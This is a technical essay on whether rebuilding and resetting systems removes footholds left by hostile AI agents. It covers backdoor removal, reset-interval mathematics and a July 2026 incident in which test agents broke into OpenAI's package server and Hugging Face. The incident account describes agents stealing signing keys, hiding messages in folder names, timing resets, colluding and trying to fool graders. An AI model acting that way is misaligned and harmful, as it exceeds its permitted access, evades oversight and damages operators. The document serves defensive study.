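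Retraining designed to remove a backdoor does better. Huang, Puri and colleagues assumed that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. The researchers reported how the further training affected the original backdoor in 40 cases, and in 35 of those its success rate fell below 5%. Traces of the trigger remained visible inside a model that had stopped misbehaving. None of the original backdoors had been built to survive retraining, so the method may work less well against ones that were.

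Other researchers change only the part of the model responsible for the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the backdoor and edits the weights so that they no longer produce activity in that direction. If W is a table of weights and r is the direction, as a vector of length 1, the usual form of this edit replaces W with W′ = W − r(rᵀW). *SafeSeek* (2026) retrains only the small set of connections that carries the backdoor, which cut the backdoor's success rate on one model from about 99% to zero. Both methods first have to locate the backdoor, which is a problem for an operator who only suspects that a model has one.

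Most companies rent or download their models, so switching to another model is more practical for them than repairing the weights. The replacement should come from a different line of training, because a model derived from the suspect one may have inherited the behaviour.

### Undoing harmful writes and keeping good ones

Suppose the payroll agent made 400 changes to the database between Monday and Friday, and three of them sent salaries to the wrong bank account. Restoring Sunday's backup undoes all 400. To undo only those three, the operator has to identify them first.

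Chevalier and colleagues describe CRIU-MR, a recovery system for Linux containers. When an intrusion detector raises an alarm, CRIU-MR saves the container's complete state, applies rules to identify malicious files and other objects, and restores the container without them. Such rules can recognise a malicious program but not a wrong account number, which looks like any other. Polinsky and colleagues report that CRIU-MR cannot determine which writes to storage are malicious, so it reverts benign writes as well.

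Some other systems log every event on the machine, so the operator can undo the harmful operations or replay the legitimate ones. This is more precise, but Chevalier and colleagues point out that it produces gigabytes of logs a day. Someone still has to judge which operations were harmful.

Repair is harder when later writes depend on a harmful one. If Wednesday's payroll run used the false account number, the database now has an accurate record of a wrong payment. Deleting that record would hide that the money was sent. The operator has to correct the account number, keep the record and enter a new transaction when the money comes back. A log of which operations read the false number can show which ones to check, but a person who understands payroll has to decide on each correction.

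### Comparing writes before they reach the database

Polinsky and colleagues try to stop harmful writes instead of undoing them:

1. A program called a proxy sends a copy of each web request to n servers that do the same job but differ internally, for example in their operating systems.
2. A second proxy collects the database writes that the servers produce and compares them, ignoring fields that naturally differ, such as the exact time.
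3. If all n writes match, the proxy passes one copy to the database. If any of them differs, it blocks the write, and all n servers restart from clean images.

There are m interchangeable servers of each kind, so the website keeps working while some restart. The design assumes that one hostile request cannot take over servers of different kinds at once. But an attacker can take them over one by one and wait for a request that happens to go only to captured servers. If the attacker controls cᵢ of the m servers of kind i, the probability of this for any one request is

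P = (c₁/m) × (c₂/m) × … × (cₙ/m).

If five of the 25 servers of each kind are captured, P is 4% with two kinds of server and 0.16% with four. Regularly restarting randomly chosen servers keeps the number of captured servers low. For a site receiving ten requests a second, one of them hostile, the researchers estimated a median of 108 seconds before the attacker could corrupt the database with two kinds of server, and 11.8 days with four. The protection reduced throughput by 65% in a two-kind version and by 83% in a four-kind one. The performance tests used identical Linux servers to stand in for the different kinds, so they measure the slowdown but not whether real differences between servers would stop an attack.

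The comparison does little against an employed agent. The payroll agent has permission to submit a change of bank details, so when it does, all n servers produce the same write and the write goes through. The design also can't stop attacks on a flaw in the web application itself, because every server runs the same application.

To catch the agent, the operator would have to compare decisions instead of servers. A second agent, running on a different model, could read the employee's original form and work out the change independently, and the database would accept the change only if both agents agreed. This works well for account numbers and salaries but poorly for notes and reports, because two honest agents rarely write the same text. The two models might also make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers often did.

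### Keeping everything, checked data or nothing

A routine reimage keeps everything outside the server's disk. No work is lost, but anything planted in the data, the agent's notes or the weights also remains. Keeping a store is reasonable only if no untrusted agent could have written to it, directly or through another program.

A stricter operator creates an empty database from trusted definitions and copies in only values that fit narrow rules. For example, an employee number must have six digits, and a salary must fall within the band for the job. Access rights come from the personnel department's list, not from the old database. The operator leaves out stored programs, unexpected columns and free text, which removes most footholds that run as code or give an agent instructions. False values in the correct format still get through, such as a thief's bank account number in place of an employee's.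 The operator has to check those against an independent source, for instance by asking employees to confirm their bank details.

Agent memory can have a strict format too. An agent could save only each task's number, its status and the fingerprints of the files it produced, instead of free-form notes. This leaves little room for a hidden instruction, though the files themselves still need checking. However, the next agent loses its predecessor's reasons for doing something, which can matter more than the status.

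Erasing everything works well for caches, test machines and web servers whose records are stored elsewhere. Erasing an agent's memory removes stored instructions but also loses progress on long tasks. Payroll records have to be kept. Even an operator who erases every file and note usually restarts the same model on the clean machine, and that model still has whatever it learned in training.

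## How often a reset must happen to be of use

Even after an operator clears every account, key and file that an agent planted, the agent may break in again an hour later. The fifth premise is that the agent cannot get back in and do harm before the next reset. Whether this is true depends on how often the operator resets the system, how quickly the agent returns, and how long it then needs.

The reset interval, T, is the time between resets. The re-entry time is the time an agent needs after a reset to regain the access it had, and m is the average re-entry time. For an employed agent, re-entry means regaining whatever access it had beyond what its job gives it.

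### The share of time an agent has control

Suppose that the agent starts trying to get back in right after each reset, and that its chance of succeeding in the next hour is always the same, however long it has been trying. Statisticians call such a waiting time exponential. If the agent keeps control until the next reset once it is in, its share of the time in control is

1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m).

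The formula comes from counting the hours when the agent is locked out. The chance that it is still locked out t hours after a reset is e^(−t/m). Adding up this chance over the whole interval gives the average number of hours the agent spends locked out, m(1 − e^(−T/m)). Dividing by T gives the share of the interval when the agent is locked out, and it has control for the rest.

| Reset interval | Agent's share if re-entry takes 48 hours on average | Agent's share if re-entry takes 30 minutes on average |
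|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1% | 57% |
| One day | 21% | 98% |
| One week | 72% | 99.7% |

After a reset, an agent might take 48 hours on average to get back in if the operator has repaired the weakness it used, because it has to find a new one. If nobody has repaired the weakness, the agent can use it again and might take only 30 minutes. At those rates, an operator who resets every hour without repairing the weakness does worse than one who repairs it and resets once a day. Justin Smith's plan to repave servers every few hours therefore depends heavily on his plan to repair vulnerable software just as fast.

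When T is much shorter than m, the share is roughly T/(2m), so halving the reset interval helps about as much as doubling the time the agent needs to return.

The share of time an agent has access matters most for harm that grows over time, such as copying records. Suppose an agent can copy 100 salary records an hour and takes 48 hours on average to get back in after a reset. With daily resets, it has about 153 hours of access in a 30-day month, enough to copy about 15,300 records. With hourly resets, it has about seven and a half hours, enough for about 740. If the company has only 500 employees, even hourly resets will probably not stop the agent from copying the whole list within a month.

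### Harm that takes time to finish

Some harm requires uninterrupted access for a length of time h. If the time between resets, T, is shorter than h and no progress survives a reset, the agent never finishes, however often it regains access.

If T is longer than h, the agent has to return within the first T − h hours after a reset to have enough time left. Its chance of failing to do so is e^(−(T−h)/m) in one cycle, and this chance multiplied by itself n times over n cycles. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore

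1 − e^(−n(T−h)/m).

The table uses h = 13 hours, a figure from the July 2026 incident, and an average re-entry time of 48 hours.

| Reset interval | Complete cycles in 30 days | Time in each cycle to return and still finish | Chance of finishing at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60 | None | 0% |
| 14 hours | 51 | 1 hour | 65% |
| 18 hours | 40 | 5 hours | 98% |
| 24 hours | 30 | 11 hours | 99.9% |

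An operator who resets daily has about an 80% chance of stopping the agent on any one day, but the agent gets 30 attempts and needs to succeed only once. A reset interval slightly longer than the harmful task gives much less protection than one slightly shorter, so an operator who can only guess at h should set the interval well below that guess.

Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues (2018), in *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control*, point out that average time to failure can guide restarts of ageing software but is the wrong measure against an attacker. Their simulated drone could stay safe for only 0.18 seconds after a breach, so the reload had to finish within that time. They gained some of that time by restricting the commands that the main software could give the motors, which meant an attacker needed longer to push the drone out of its safe range. An operator can slow an agent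 in a similar way, for example by limiting how much data any program can send out in an hour.

### When the assumptions fail

The zero for 12-hour resets depends on the agent losing all its progress each time. If the agent can save partial work somewhere the reset does not reach, it can continue where it left off. With 12-hour resets and an average re-entry time of 48 hours, the agent has control about 11.5% of the time, so it accumulates 13 hours of access in about five days. The fifth premise therefore relies on the fourth, because a file of notes in a retained database can let the agent finish a task that the resets would otherwise prevent.

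Some harm happens too quickly for any practical reset schedule to prevent. The agent that reached Azure Key Vault did so within five minutes of starting its search, and sending out a stolen key takes seconds.

The assumption that the chance of re-entry is constant is also doubtful. An agent that remembers how it got in last time will usually return faster, unless the operator has closed that way in. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access through a server the company had just rebuilt. But the formula can overstate the danger when a way in takes a minimum amount of time. If an agent must wait for a nightly job to run its code, hourly resets may clear that code before the job starts.

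Many copies working at once shorten the wait. If 96 copies try independently and each would need 48 hours on average, the first one gets in after 30 minutes on average. This moves the operator from the better column of the table above to the worse one, even though the agent is no more skilled. Copies of the same model probably repeat many of one another's attempts, so the real reduction would be smaller. But operators now run so many agents that they should not estimate m from a test with a single agent.

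### Fixed and random schedules

An agent that knows when the next reset is due can plan around it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, such as the defender resetting the server, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each move carries a fixed penalty, and a player's score is the share of time they were in control minus their average penalty over time.

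When the attacker learns nothing during the game, regular resets work better than randomly spaced ones of the same average frequency. Random spacing puts some resets close together, when the attacker has probably not returned yet, and leaves long gaps elsewhere. If the attacker takes 48 hours on average to re-enter, it is in control 21% of the time with resets every 24 hours, and 33% of the time when the intervals are exponentially distributed with an average of 24 hours.

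Regular resets are the wrong choice if the attacker can find out when the last reset happened, because it can then work out the timetable, move immediately after each reset and control the resource almost all the time. Drawing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution prevents this, because the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker then gains nothing from knowing when the last reset was. In their simulations, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed period plus a random delay after each reset, which raised its score by between 15% and 140%.

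An employed agent can usually tell when a reset happened, because it can see that its machine has just started. Random timing therefore makes sense, since the agent could predict the next reset on a fixed schedule. But exponentially distributed intervals are a poor defense against long tasks. If they average 12 hours, an agent that has just got in has about a 34% chance of completing a 13-hour task undisturbed. An operator could instead choose each interval at random between six and 12 hours, so that the agent can't predict the exact time of the next reset and never has 13 hours between resets.

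Resets can also make an attack unprofitable. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to a company with 10,000 keys that protect documents. Stealing the keys costs an attacker $10,000, and each stolen key earns $4 a year. The attacker needs three months of undetected access to break even, so a rational attacker won't start if the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months. At $1 per replacement, this costs the company about $4 per key per year.

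In the paper's password example, the best reset schedule depends heavily on the price of an attack. A reset costs the company $17, and control of the account is worth $2 a day to either side. If a stolen password costs an attacker $20, resets at random intervals averaging ten days are enough to keep the attacker away. If it costs only $4, the company gets the best value from resetting the password about every 289 days, and the attacker has control most of the time. When breaking in is that cheap, the company should spend its money on making break-ins harder, for instance by requiring another proof of identity at login.

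An AI agent might not give up for such reasons. It does not pay for its own computing time, and another attempt may have no downside for it except a higher risk of detection. Van Dijk and colleagues also intend the game for attackers who want lasting control, not for those with a single mission. An agent that only wants to copy one signing key does not need to keep control afterwards.

Most organisations have more than one system to protect, and *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources. Suppose that an agent needs any one of ten servers, that it returns to each independently after 48 hours on average, and that the operator resets each server hourly at unrelated times. The agent controls a given server 1% of the time, but at least one of the ten about 10% of the time. With daily resets, it controls at least one about 91% of the time. If the agent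 needed all ten at once, it would almost never control them all, even with daily resets. It therefore helps to arrange systems so that no single one is enough.

### Secrets split among several servers

The theory of regular resets started with an attacker who moves between machines, which cryptographers call a mobile adversary. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) modelled viruses that spread through a network while its owners clean infected machines at the same rate. The attacker can infect only a fixed fraction of the machines in one round, but can reach every machine over time. The attacker therefore eventually obtains any secret stored whole on one machine, even if the owners clean that machine every day.

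Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a certain number of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at that height. Server 1 stores the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, server 2 stores 13, and server 3 stores 16. Any two servers can work out the line and find the 7, but one server cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

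A mobile adversary could still copy one share in January and another in March. Amir Herzberg and colleagues (1995) proposed proactive secret sharing to prevent this. The servers regularly replace their shares without changing the secret or ever putting it together:

1. The servers jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 2x. Each contributes a part, so none of them controls the result.
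2. Each server adds its height on the new line to its old share. The shares become 12, 17 and 22, which lie on y = 7 + 5x, so the secret is still 7.
3. Each server erases its old share.

If an attacker has the old share from server 1 (10) and the new share from server 2 (17), the line through them gives 3, which is the wrong secret. The attacker therefore has to steal two shares between one replacement and the next. The time between replacements limits the attacker as the time between resets does, but replacement also makes a share stolen earlier useless. If a whole key is stored on one server, reimaging that server does not make a stolen copy useless.

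This protects a signing key well, because servers can sign jointly with their shares without assembling the key. But an agent with permission to request signatures can still request a false one, as it can when the key is in a hardware module.

### Resetting copies of a service in turn

A similar idea can protect a whole service, such as a file store. Several machines, called replicas, each keep a copy of the data and carry out every request, and a client accepts an answer only if enough replicas return it. The system has to tolerate Byzantine faults, in which a faulty or captured replica may do anything, including sending different false messages to different machines.

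A system with four replicas can tolerate one captured replica. Three replicas must agree on each decision, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those two is honest, so the system cannot make two contradictory decisions. In general, a system needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f captured ones.

Without resets, an attacker can capture the replicas one by one over several years. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, solved this by resetting them in turn, whether or not anyone suspects them:

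1. A hardware timer on each replica regularly hands control to a small program in memory that an attacker cannot rewrite.
2. The replica restarts and gets new keys for its messages, so that an attacker with the old keys cannot impersonate it.
3. It compares its data with fingerprints that the other replicas agree on, and fetches only the parts that are wrong or out of date.

Castro and Liskov's system can survive any number of captures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are captured within any one window of vulnerability. The window is the longest time from a replica's capture to its recovery, plus twice the longest time between key changes. In normal conditions, they kept the window to two to ten minutes with little effect on the service's response time.

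Even a short window leaves some risk. As a rough illustration, suppose all four replicas are clean at the start of each ten-minute window, and an attacker would take 48 hours on average to capture each one, independently of the others. The chance of capturing two in the same window is about 0.007%. But a 30-day month has 4,320 windows, so the chance of this happening at least once in the month is about 27%.

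Systems can also limit the damage when attackers exceed the threshold. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (2025) describes how replicas that have accepted contradictory records can recover by undoing a short stretch of recent history. If messages arrive within a known time, an attacker can cause at most one such contradiction when controlling up to five-ninths of the replicas, and at most two when controlling up to two-thirds.

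Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, which Yih Huang and Arun Sood developed at George Mason University, is a simpler, related method. Virtual servers take turns serving the public. Each goes offline after a short turn so the operator's software can restore it from a clean image, and another takes its place. The servers do not vote on answers, so a captured server can give false ones until its turn ends.

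### Resets that an attacker can delay

These designs assume that each reset finishes on time. Many networked systems are asynchronous, meaning their designers set no limit on how long a message or a calculation may take. Designers often prefer this because an attacker can't break a timing assumption that the design doesn't make. But *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) proved that if attackers can capture too many replicas in a limited time, an asynchronous system cannot guarantee that they stay below the threshold, because the resets may come too late.

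An attacker who captures a replica can slow its clock to delay its recovery while taking over others. *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2005) describes an attack on the recovery scheme of CODEX, a service that stores secrets across several servers. Castro and Liskov's hardware timer avoids the problem if an attacker cannot change its speed, but they noted that software could reset the timers on some computers of the time.

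In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues (2007) put the clocks and the reset commands in a small separate subsystem with its own network. They also let replicas call for an early reset of a replica that misbehaves. If the system tolerates f captured replicas, an early reset requires f + 1 accusers, so captured replicas cannot force resets of honest ones by themselves.

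Extra replicas have to cover for those that are restarting. To tolerate f captured replicas while up to k others restart, a service like Castro and Liskov's needs 3f + 2k + 1 replicas in this design, so tolerating one capture and one restart takes six replicas instead of four. If each reset takes ten minutes and only one replica restarts at a time, a full round of six takes at least an hour. Reserving time for early resets doubles that to two hours. Shortening the interval further would require faster resets or more replicas restarting at once, and the latter would again require extra machines.

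The natural lower limit for the interval is to reset a server after every request. Polinsky and colleagues considered this for their web servers because it would prevent an attacker from accumulating captured servers, but they judged it too resource-intensive in most cases.

### Identical replicas and shared flaws

The main objection to replicas is that the attacker does not have to break into each one separately. If four replicas run the same software, they share the same flaws. The attacker may take 48 hours to find a flaw but may need only a minute to use it on the other three, so the calculation that gave a 27% risk no longer applies. Tanha, Hashim and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance*, call this fate sharing. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that when failures are strongly linked, exceeding the limit may be as likely as a single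 failure, in which case the replicas add nothing.

The usual response is to make the replicas different. They can run different operating systems and independently written programs, and different people can manage them in different places. The operator can also randomize a program's internal layout each time a replica restarts. Castro and Liskov do not consider this a strong defense on its own, but it works better with frequent resets, because the attacker has to defeat each version before the next one replaces it.

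However, Tanha and colleagues point out that the number of operating systems available for varying the replicas is limited, and a service that tolerates two captured replicas already needs seven in total. Each additional system also needs its own patches and staff who understand it. Even varied replicas can run the same flawed application or contain the same mistakes, as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students did.

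Diversity also fails if one agent administers every replica, because the agent has a valid account on each and does not need to exploit a flaw in any of the operating systems. To keep the same system from being able to change all four replicas, the operator would have to give each one a separate administrator. If those administrators are AI agents, they should run on models from different developers.

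## Two rebuilds after AI agents broke in, July 2026

The formulas for choosing a reset interval depend on the re-entry time, which operators can rarely observe. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a server that AI agents had taken over, and its logs show how long agents needed to take over the new one. Agents from the same series of tests also broke into Hugging Face, which then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

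OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI says that 198 of the exercises have never been solved by any model in its tests. The company had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they installed software from a shared package server, Artifactory.

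### Nine days with administrator access

Agents had been leaving notes for one another on this server since May. On 26 June, some of them found a flaw that let them use their ordinary shared credential to gain administrator access. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They then added plug-ins, small programs that extend what the server can do, and used them to run commands on it.

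An OpenAI team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the board again, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents exposed their activity by overloading the server, which became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, the plug-ins and other changes. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

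### The new server and how long it lasted

A rebuilt Artifactory server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. According to OpenAI, switching to it wiped the cache and erased all the messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the new server as freshly initialised. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation later, at OpenAI's offices.

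OpenAI also closed the agents' way in by no longer giving new research jobs the shared credential, blocking the vulnerable routes for obtaining tokens, and restricting the kinds of requests agents could send. Agents still got back in, although this was a good reset by most standards. OpenAI had replaced the server instead of cleaning it, emptied its cache and repaired the known weakness.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the rebuild | Time since the earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues studied |
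|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts to reach outside addresses fail | 6 July, 12:56 | 12 hours | Before these runs |
| Agents reach the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours | 3 hours |
| First entry on a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 63 hours | 19 hours |
| Agents steal the signing key and become administrators | 13 July, 08:46 | 175 hours | 132 hours |

The 47 hours probably overstate how long the agents needed. OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them on 7 July, and the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 that day. The agents may therefore have needed only about three hours to reach the internet. With daily resets, an agent that takes 47 hours on average to return is in control about 22% of the time, and one that takes three hours is in control about 88% of the time. One observation cannot establish an average. An operator estimating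 the return time should count only the hours when agents were running.

Re-entry also took much longer for some kinds of access than for others. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens that were valid for a year, but their attempts to use the server as administrators failed. They succeeded four days later by using another unknown flaw. The repairs of 6 July seem to have delayed a second takeover, although they did little to keep agents off the internet. An operator should estimate a separate re-entry time for each kind of access that could do harm.

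### New ways into a clean server

The agents found other flaws in the same software, and nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that they returned through an old account or plug-in. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The rebuilt server probably contained several of these when it went online.

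The rebuild closed only the ways in that someone had already found. In early July, OpenAI's responders understood the token flaw and blocked it. The leaders of the response did not yet understand how important the message board was or how much the agents were cooperating, so the rebuild erased the existing messages but did not prevent new ones.

Agents posted to the new message board by creating folders in the server's cache and writing their messages in the folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, not administrator access. Agents needed to install packages for their work, so they got these permissions back as soon as the tests resumed.

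Wijk and colleagues traced the main new message board to an agent that did not know of any earlier one. While looking for a way to cheat, this agent discovered that it could create folders, and it noticed traces of other agents in the cache. About seven hours after that discovery, it decided that its exercise was impossible and used a folder name to ask for help. This looks more like a fresh discovery than a memory, though the research model may have learned the idea of a message board in training, and training may have made the agent more inclined to look for other agents. In either case, the ability to create a message board returned when the model did.

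### Messages that outlived the agents

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board. They used it partly to keep information through resets. The agents' containers sometimes crashed and reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and deleted recent activity from its record. Its messages on the board remained, so some agents saved copies of their notes there. An agent with little computing budget left passed its findings to another that had the same exercise and a much larger budget.

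Agents also studied the timing of the resets. One set up a program that reported to the board at regular intervals, so the others could tell when a reset had happened because the reports would stop. Another used the gap between two waves of resets to predict a third and persuaded others to hurry, but no reset came at the predicted time. These efforts support the assumption in *FlipIt* that an attacker may try to learn the defender's timetable.

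Some agents wanted to cause a reset so that their practice targets would restart from altered, easier versions they had put in the server's cache, a plan similar to the image substitution that OpenAI found. Others hoped a reset would delete the evidence that they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have. One agent volunteered to force a reset and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the experiment. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July.

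At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. By early that day, all 11 agents identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack had stopped too. About 31 hours after the mass stop, the remaining agents stole Artifactory's signing key. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted a method the earlier agents had developed for signing messages.

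A foothold can survive if the agents' shared notes remain after a restart, or if agents that have read the notes are still running after the notes are cleared. If an operator restarts the agents on Monday and replaces the server on Tuesday, the agents can read the notes again on Monday night and repost them on Wednesday. It is safer to stop all the agents, clear every place where they could have written, and only then start new ones.

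### A signing key in the cache

On 13 July, agents stole the signing key by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory handled one type of package. They used the key to forge an administrator token, which the server accepted. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

On that day, agents running on a different research model searched the cache. In a part that anyone could read without signing in, they found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all left over from the earlier activity. They made a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make new administrator credentials at any time.

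This is the clearest real case so far of one agent gaining access through files another left behind. The two models had different final training, and the second did not need to remember anything because the files contained all the necessary information. It is not clear whether the earlier agents left the files for others on purpose, but the files were just as useful either way. If OpenAI had deleted every account and program the agents had created but kept the cache and the signing key, the agents could still have regained administrator access.

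A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. They also took control of the machine that the package server ran on and created another administrator account. Agents also gained administrator access to the cluster, a group of servers that one control system manages.

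### Removing the server and the model

OpenAI's second response went much further than its first. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. They reimaged the servers they knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

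This time, OpenAI blocked the research containers from using Artifactory instead of relying on another new server, and later removed Artifactory from that environment altogether. It also required every research job there to run inside a small virtual machine, which at first had no outgoing network access. These changes removed the old signing key's main use in that environment and meant that agents could no longer get out through any undiscovered flaws in Artifactory.

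The company also stopped using the model, the part of the system its first rebuild had left unchanged. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July, they found another version still running with little traffic and shut it down. An organisation can lose track of a model version as easily as an unused account, so it needs a complete list of the copies it runs to be sure it has withdrawn one.

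### From one worker to several clusters

The agents had turned to Hugging Face because they suspected it held ExploitGym solutions or records of earlier attempts. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its investigation, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents worked from an outside party's test service, which they had taken over on 9 July. Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from that service.

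At 16:07 on 11 July, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process datasets for the site. In under 13 hours, agents had administrator access on several clusters. Much of this came from one credential, which Hugging Face had shared among several clusters and had mistakenly given full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By 13 July, the agents had several kinds of foothold:

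- control programs on workers, which collected their instructions from public web services
- a group of containers that kept restarting itself across 11 servers
- an outside machine that they had connected to Hugging Face's private network
- a stolen signing key, with which they could make valid tokens, and many other credentials

Hugging Face's workers ran in containers, which are easy to replace, but replacing them would not have been enough. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* explains that servers under the agents' control infected each new container by downloading the attack program again from a public website. This required no scheduled job or hidden file on disk in the containers. Hatagale's employer sells security testing, but this account is consistent with what is known of other attacks from beneath the replaced layer.

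### Why Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its systems

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, before it knew whose they were. It also contacted the cloud company hosting the outside test service, so that the agents would lose their base there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists the other steps. The company fixed the flaws that had let datasets run code, removed the footholds and rebuilt the compromised servers. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution.

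The rebuild eventually covered about a third of the infrastructure, partly because nobody could tell which files were dangerous. The agents had scattered code from their exercises across the systems. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, writes that responders could not distinguish this code from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about.

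A strong practical argument for rebuilding is that AI agents can produce far more suspicious files than people can examine. An investigator who has to judge each one can also mistakenly delete something harmless or keep something dangerous. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, concluded from the incident that organisations should rebuild from known-good images rather than reconstruct steps that an agent may have invented. It also advises them to test within a month whether they can recover quickly from such images.

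The agents' logs were an equally poor guide to which credentials the agents had stolen. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the agents' method. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the other 75% working.

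Some independent evidence suggests that the replacement worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents at OpenAI noticed their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that a token was invalid. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible.

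### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them mainly wanted to know how ExploitGym scored their work. Many already had a method for calculating the flags. But they believed a second check would review their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, without attacking anyone.

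To study the attackers' motives, the researchers had AI agents classify 100 of those that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also did not cover the period after 13 July, so their findings may not apply to the agents that used the leftover key on 19 July.

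An agent trying to get test answers has little reason to hide a foothold from people for months. OpenAI found that its agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Many of the footholds were therefore relatively easy to find once someone looked. Neither case shows whether a rebuild would remove footholds that an agent had carefully hidden to keep lasting control.

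The cases show that agents will do work that benefits only other agents. Some set up programs to report on the scoring system after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that might help the group. Similarly, an agent could leave a foothold to help a successor without having any long-term plan of its own.

The cases are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were working on hacking exercises, some of them impossible, with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product in early experiments after the incident, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

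### The five premises in each case

The table covers OpenAI's rebuild of 6 July and Hugging Face's full response, including the replacement of credentials.

| Premise | OpenAI, 6 July | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Everything planted lies inside what the reset replaces | Held for the plants on the server | Failed, so the company also had to cut off outside access |
| The source of the rebuild is clean | Held as far as anyone knows, but the software had unknown flaws | Held, according to the company's own checks |
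| No old credential or privilege works afterwards | Held as far as anyone knows | Held for the credentials that agents are known to have tried |
| What the operator carries over contains no plant | Doubtful, because the same model returned | Failed for uploaded datasets, but the company repaired the flaws they used |
| The agent cannot get back in and finish before the next reset | Failed | Barely tested |

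OpenAI's new server had none of the old accounts, plug-ins or messages. But in May, agents had set up two relay programs on Hugging Face's public site, and replacing a server at OpenAI could not have removed those. OpenAI has no evidence that the relay programs contributed to the July attack. The outside machine on Hugging Face's private network was a more serious foothold that a rebuild alone would not remove, so the company had to cancel the machine's access separately.

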